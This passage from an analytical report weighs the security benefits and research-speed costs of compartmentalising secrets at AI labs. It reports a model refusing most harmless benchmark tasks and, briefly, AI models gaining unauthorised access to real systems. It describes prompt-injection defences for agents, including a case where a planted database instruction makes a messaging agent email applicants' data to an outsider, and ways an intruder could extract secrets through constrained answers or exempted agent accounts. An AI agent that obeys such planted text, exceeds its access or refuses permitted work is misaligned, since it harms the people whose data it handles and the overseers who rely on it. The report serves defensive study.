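CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. Suppose a researcher asks the agent to summarise last night's failed runs and send the summary to her team. The privileged model reads only her request and writes a program that fetches the logs, has them summarised and sends the summary to the team. The quarantined model reads the logs and writes the summary, but can't use any tools. Instructions planted in the logs might distort the summary but couldn't add a recipient. The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it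 can block transfers that the lab's policies forbid.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks with planted attacks, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, suits compartments well because its labels can list everyone who may read a document. Only people on both lists may read material that combines two documents (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If ALPINE has 12 members and SUMMIT has 15, and two people belong to both, an answer that draws on both compartments can go only to those two. A lab with ISL3 membership lists already has much of what it needs to write such labels.

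If the main model read every document itself, reading one restricted file would limit where the agent could send anything it wrote afterwards. FIDES can instead store a restricted file's text where the main model can't read it. When the main model needs a fact from the file, a quarantined model answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and the lab's policy can allow that answer through. A yes or no reveals at most one bit. Extracting a 2-megabyte code base would take 16 million such answers, but a 100-character description of an idea would take at most 800. If an intruder already suspects that a certain kind of data doubles training efficiency, a single answer could confirm it.

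With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, all the designs that Costa and colleagues tested let practical attacks through, so someone has to write good policies. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using the same model when that model was GPT-4o, and 16% more when it was OpenAI's o1.

#### When agents give each other work

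Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents working as a group, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The researchers asked the group to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details, but planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator stuck to their plans. But the coordinator copied text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted command and emailed the details to the outsider.

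Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, if any agent in a hierarchy of two or more can read untrusted data, some task will cause that data to reach an agent as a command. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into a trusted instruction and a set of sealed values that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The software rejects any instruction that depends on data from a tool.

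They tried 949 attacks on each combination of model and protection, using a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
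| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, but a patient intruder might still succeed. The result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an intruder who planted one instruction a day would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in two years. Real attackers also adapt their methods to the model. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same environment, so its low attack success rate may partly reflect general caution. Multi-CaMeL's record of no successful attacks is more convincing because its design rules out this kind of redirection.

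The protection makes agents less useful. On a different benchmark, which tests multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest. The loss could be larger in research, because CaMeL's privileged model has to write its plan before it sees any data, but someone debugging a training run usually chooses each step after seeing the result of the last.

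CaMeL and FIDES also treat the user's own requests as trustworthy. If an intruder controls Dr. Chen's account, the intruder's questions count as legitimate, and protection against planted text won't stop them. The lab has to check whether Dr. Chen may read the answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without policies on who may receive which data, so their results show how well the systems resist hijacking, not whether they stop a user from learning too much.

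### RAND's stricter rule

At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using AI coding assistants that run in an outside company's cloud. Such an assistant sends parts of the code to its vendor, where an intruder in the vendor's systems might read them. An AI developer could apparently use agents and still comply by running its own model on its own machines. A local agent with access to every project would still be a confused deputy and would conflict with ISL4's limits on shared systems, so each compartment would probably need its own agent.

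Giving each compartment its own copy of the model would help protect the insights but make the weights harder to protect, since twelve compartments would need at least twelve copies. A shared model service that deleted each request after answering it would avoid the extra copies, but text from every compartment would still pass through one system.

Monitoring would need to change too. ISL3 calls for an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. A lab-wide agent does something like this all day, so the lab might exempt its account from the alert. An intruder who took over the account would then be exempt too. The federal agency's scanning account gave CISA's red team a similar opportunity.

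### Could agents strengthen the compartments?

Agents might also reduce the number of people who see sensitive code. If an agent can make a change and run the tests, a researcher may not need to read another team's code herself. An agent inside ALPINE could write the summary Dr. Chen needs, so no one has to give her access to the recipe. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who knew a method from 300 to ten reduced the chance of a leak through departing staff from 98% to 13%.

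Agents could reduce the number of people with access, but this benefit is still mostly hypothetical because no leading lab has published figures on it. People who review an agent's changes still have to read at least some of the code. An agent that writes summaries might also answer hundreds of an intruder's questions in a row, whereas a colleague would probably become suspicious much sooner.

Agents can leave fuller records than people do, because a log of an agent's work can include every file it opened and every command it ran, while someone who reads a file on a screen leaves little trace of what they did with it. The filing in the OpenAI case describes the engineer's searches, which suggests that the tool kept some record of them, but nothing public indicates that the searches raised an alarm. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording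 Device at OpenAI* (2026) says staff found the recorder behind a television about two days after he allegedly installed it.

Anthropic reviews its internal coding agents' activity after the fact, and in August 2026 it said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models. Such reviews can shorten an intruder's stay but can't prevent the first theft. Anthropic therefore also uses closed environments or classifiers for its most autonomous agents, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. People still have to act on automated warnings, and when Anthropic's monitors flagged flawed training environments earlier in 2026, human reviewers dismissed some warnings as false alarms.

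Detailed logs also contain the code that the agents read. If a lab keeps these logs in one place, the people and programs that review them can read material from every compartment, much as Ames could read about nearly every Soviet case. The lab can avoid this by storing each compartment's logs separately and giving a central team only the account names, the times and how many files were opened. That team could still notice if an account's agent suddenly opened files in six compartments, but it could not read the files themselves.

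## What do compartments cost in research speed at AI labs?

No AI lab has published a measurement of how much compartments slow its research. The public record consists of some staff numbers, a few complaints and a delay to one model. A lab loses time once when it builds its defences, and again whenever people wait for access, repeat work they didn't know about or miss a result they could have used. It may also find it harder to hire researchers, and its mistakes may last longer if fewer people can see them.

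### Engineers taken off other work

The best-documented loss is staff time. In April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says it also took some researchers off pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and reinforcement learning. Its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for ten weeks on average, they spent about 29 engineer-years on this work. Most of that time came out of product development, so research probably lost much less, but Anthropic didn't say how many researchers moved or for how long.

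OpenAI did something similar in August. AsiaOne, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI said that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in its last security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The two figures probably describe the same effort. If it lasted a month, it took about 2% of all OpenAI product engineers' working time for the year.

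A lab may never quite finish building its defences. In November, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, in which outside researchers will use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences.

The closest thing to a reported research delay comes from Anthropic. A spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The length of the delay isn't public.

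None of these figures isolates the effect of compartments. Both companies were improving their security in general, and Anthropic had another reason to slow down that spring. In April it froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks its models practise on, for about a month because too many were broken or rewarded cheating. Even with its internal records, Anthropic would have trouble working out how much of any slowdown came from security.

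### Waiting for access

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the daily burden to be minimal at ISL1 and ISL2 and noticeable at ISL3. They expect much more friction at ISL4, partly because staff have to review and monitor the remaining weak points closely, often by hand. At ISL5, the rules allow no exceptions, even when a system is down and work has stopped. They expect these measures to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights would, but they don't give a percentage for any level.

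There is little evidence from inside AI labs. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI's information tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but it names no source for this and doesn't say how many teams were frustrated or how much collaboration slowed.

Small interruptions can noticeably slow research. If a researcher makes four access requests a week and loses half an hour on each, that is two hours, or 5% of a 40-hour week. An experiment that waits one working day a month for approval is also delayed by about 5%, though the researcher can do something else in the meantime. Automatic approval for agents, which need access far more often than people do, would remove some of these waits.

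A lab could measure how much compartments slow research by introducing them in stages and choosing at random which teams go first. It could then compare how long experiments take from proposal to result in teams with and without compartments. The comparison would capture waiting time, but it would miss ideas that nobody had because the necessary facts were in separate compartments.

### Indirect evidence from software teams

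Studies of ordinary technology companies give some idea of what happens when people can't easily see or discuss each other's work. They are indirect evidence, because none tested secrecy or measured AI research.

Jaspan and colleagues (2018), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of a Monolithic Repository*, surveyed Google engineers who had used both a single shared repository and separate ones for each project. The engineers valued seeing the whole codebase because they could find code to reuse and examples of how to use it. Records from their software tools supported this. Separate repositories also had advantages, including better control over access. A lab that splits up its repository would therefore lose visibility that engineers use, but the study gives no figure for how much more slowly they would work.

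*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) found that tasks split between sites took about two and a half times as long as similar tasks at one site, largely because they involved more people. If crossing a compartment boundary slowed tasks as much, a lab's total working time would rise by 7.5% with 5% of its work crossing a boundary, and by 30% with 20%. A boundary could slow work more than distance does, because colleagues at another site can at least answer a question. It could also slow work less if the people on both sides work in the same building and exchange prepared summaries.

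Contact between groups can also shrink without anyone forbidding it. *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration among Information Workers* (Yang et al., 2022) followed more than 61,000 Microsoft employees as the company moved to remote work in 2020. The share of their collaboration time spent with people in other groups fell by about a quarter. The study didn't establish whether the company's products suffered.

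Compartments could also lead teams to repeat each other's failed experiments, which can use as much computing power as successful ones. A lab could reduce this waste with a catalogue of every experiment's title and outcome, but an intruder would learn a great deal from it, much as Hanssen did from the FBI's open descriptions of restricted files. A safer option is to have a reviewer inside each group of related compartments check new proposals against old results. Because this job crosses compartments, the reviewer would need closer monitoring than most staff.

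### Hiring and morale

According to EconoTimes, Reuters reported that the labs' comparatively open research practices help them recruit and encourage creative work. If so, a lab that adds compartments could lose some of its best people before its experiments slow down.

The strictest measures would put off the most people. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, who predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Government background checks can take months or years. By one count, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might not pass these checks. City AM mentions concern about xenophobia in the industry's response to espionage.

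Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, replied that its highest security level would affect only small groups, because most of a lab's work doesn't require reading the weights. This answers Ball's objection fairly well for weights, but is less convincing for research methods, which many more people need to know. The 2026 report on algorithmic insights, which Nevo co-wrote, acknowledges that protecting these insights requires broader restrictions on daily work.

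How much compartments slow research depends on how many people need the protected details. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets in 2024, but that probably only dozens at a given lab needed the key details of any one breakthrough. If he was right, most researchers could work under light rules. Compartments can also make vetting less disruptive, since new employees can start on less sensitive projects while their checks continue.

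Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade, as an example of companies that manage this. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This shows that well-paid technical staff will accept secrecy. But trading firms often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, and AI labs in California would struggle to stop people from joining a competitor.

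### The argument over speed

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders facing intense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to AsiaOne, DePue added that they valued speed over security, even against America's greatest adversaries. The post describes the pressure on executives but doesn't show that they are right to give in to it. Some OpenAI employees who raised security concerns also got the impression that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security.

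A reasonable argument for favoring speed over compartments is that a lab can let its old methods leak as long as it keeps inventing new ones. A secret that will be out of date in six months may not be worth protecting for two years, and a lab that falls behind has less worth stealing. Faster research also brings in the revenue that pays for security.

Inventing new methods faster protects a lab's lead much better against a one-off loss than against a standing compromise. An intruder who stays inside gets the new methods too, so the lab doesn't increase its lead over whoever employs him. Aschenbrenner similarly argued in Situational Awareness that working at 90% of full speed and keeping the results is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He also thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would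 not.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to demand strict security eventually, and argued that labs would lose more time if they had to introduce it all at once. RAND later found that shielded buildings, separate suppliers and vetted staff can take years to arrange, which supports this argument. However, the finding supports early planning more clearly than early adoption, because a lab can design a building with separate wings long before it forbids people to walk between them.

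Harjas (2026) goes further in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, arguing that America shouldn't let its labs push ahead at all until they can withstand a state's hackers, because the theft of an AI system that can do research better than people would erase the American lead. Harjas treats theft as nearly certain and accepts a slowdown of any length, so the argument offers little help to a lab deciding between light and strict compartments.

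Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that RAND's experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular organisation. That depends on how large the lab's lead is, how likely the lab is to lose that lead and how much the compartments slow its work.

### A break-even calculation

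These three quantities fit into a simple sum. Let s be the slowdown, T the number of months it lasts, L the lab's lead over a foreign rival in months, and Δp the amount by which compartments reduce the chance of losing that lead to theft. Compartments pay for themselves if

Δp × L > s × T

A 5% slowdown over 24 months costs 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months of progress. With a six-month lead, the compartments have to reduce the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points, since 0.20 × 6 is also 1.2. The same calculation for other cases gives the minimum reduction needed:

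| Slowdown over 24 months | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 5% | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 10% | 80 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| 20% | Never pays | 80 points | 40 points |

These numbers illustrate the trade-off and don't estimate any lab's position, but they suggest that light compartments are easy to justify. If ISL2 slows research by 2%, it needs to reduce the risk by only 8 percentage points to be worthwhile for a lab with a six-month lead. A lab with a three-month lead would struggle to justify any measure that slowed its research by 10%.

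The sum also overstates the harm from slower research if theft is already likely. If an intruder takes everything, the foreign rival catches up whether or not the lab slowed down, so the 1.2 months only matter if the secrets stay safe. Suppose the chance of losing the lead is p without compartments and q with them. The expected lead is then 6 × (1 − p) months without compartments and 4.8 × (1 − q) months with them. To break even at p = 50%, compartments need to reduce the risk by 12.5 percentage points instead of 20, and at p = 90%, by only 2.5. Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90% speed with nothing is the extreme case, in which theft is certain without better security. A lab that thinks its secrets are fairly safe has much less reason to accept the slowdown.

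Theft may also erase only part of the lead. In the earlier example with twelve projects, quarterly resets and a vulnerable identity provider, an intruder collected 32% of what he would have from a flat network. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the material stolen, compartments save about four months of a six-month lead whenever there is an intruder. They are then worth a 5% slowdown if the chance of a standing compromise is above roughly 30%. The assumption of proportional loss favors compartments, since the stolen 32% could include one decisive idea.

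Faster AI development could make compartments either more or less worthwhile. If research agents triple the pace of research and compartments still slow it by the same percentage, the lab loses three times as much research, but an intruder also collects three times as much each month. The balance shifts if delays don't shrink as research speeds up. A human approval that takes a day barely delays a month-long experiment, but it doubles the time needed for one that an agent finishes in a day.

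### When a rival stays open

The break-even calculation includes only one lab and one foreign rival. Compartments are less attractive if a second American lab works at full speed without them, because that lab gains 1.2 months on the compartmentalized lab over two years and the foreign rival can steal from it instead.

Suppose two labs are equally advanced and know much the same things, so a theft from either one wipes out their shared six-month lead. Each has a 50% chance of losing its secrets within two years. Compartments would reduce this to 30% but slow research by 5%. The results below assume that the thefts are independent.

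| Who adopts compartments | Chance that neither lab loses its secrets | Expected gain in lead over the foreign rival | Cost of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | None | None |
| One | 35% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months against the other lab |
| Both | 49% | 1.4 months | 1.2 months against the foreign rival |

A lab that adopts compartments alone falls 1.2 months behind its competitor for an expected gain of 0.6 months over the foreign rival. The competitor, which stays open, gets the same gain without slowing down. If both adopt compartments, neither falls behind the other, and the gain slightly exceeds the time lost. Each lab can therefore have a good reason to stay open even though both would be better off with compartments. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons. It means that DePue's description of the executives' incentives and Aschenbrenner's advice to the country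 can both be right.

In this example, a 10% slowdown would delay both labs by 2.4 months, more than the 1.4 months they gain by acting together. With a twelve-month lead, the gain doubles to about 2.9 months, which exceeds the delay. Requiring strict compartments at every lab therefore makes sense only if the country's lead is long or the compartments work considerably better than assumed here.

A lab also has more reason to adopt compartments on its own if it knows something its competitors don't. If it has a method that puts it four months ahead of everyone, a thief can't steal that method from a less protected lab instead, so the lab gets the full benefit of protecting it. This favours strict compartments around a few unshared discoveries and lighter ones around methods that every leading lab already uses.

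The government could remove the competitive penalty by setting the same requirements for every lab. Anne Neuberger, who supports such requirements, has pointed to a gap between what the labs say about AI's risks and what they spend on security, Faisal reported. Anthropic favours a verifiable agreement to coordinate the pace of AI development across the industry, which would address the same competitive pressure. Neither measure would bind a foreign developer that has no secrets worth protecting and can work in the open.

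### Scrutiny from inside and outside

Compartments may also reduce the number of people who can notice that a project is going wrong. Mills reported that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Employees can make informed objections to a model only if they know what it can do. If a lab tells only 30 employees about a new model's abilities, nobody else there can make those objections, and all 30 may work for the project's leader.

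Secrecy rules can also lead to disputes over what employees may tell outsiders. By October 2, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who, the company said, had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face intrusion and that they responded to the allegations in a public letter. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

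Outsiders can't easily decide who is right, because the evidence includes information OpenAI considers confidential. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, says the case raises questions about independent testing. Nothing public shows that a compartment caused the dispute. But stricter compartments would create more confidentiality rules like these, and employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less to evaluators. RAND's levels both protect and restrict disclosure, since ISL2 includes protection for whistleblowers and ISL4 has the lab review what its staff publish.

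Outside reviewers also need some access. In August, after some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. Such a review may require reading internal records, so a lab with compartments has to decide which compartments to open to the reviewers.

Evaluators give an intelligence service more people to target, but a small group adds little risk. At the invented rate of 0.1% per person a year used earlier, a team of six would add a risk of about 1.2% over two years, compared with 10% for fifty authorised employees. The evaluators' access matters more than their number. If they can only question a model and read selected records inside the lab, a stolen account exposes only those records. Evaluators who can search every compartment need the same close monitoring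 as a counterintelligence officer with access to every case.
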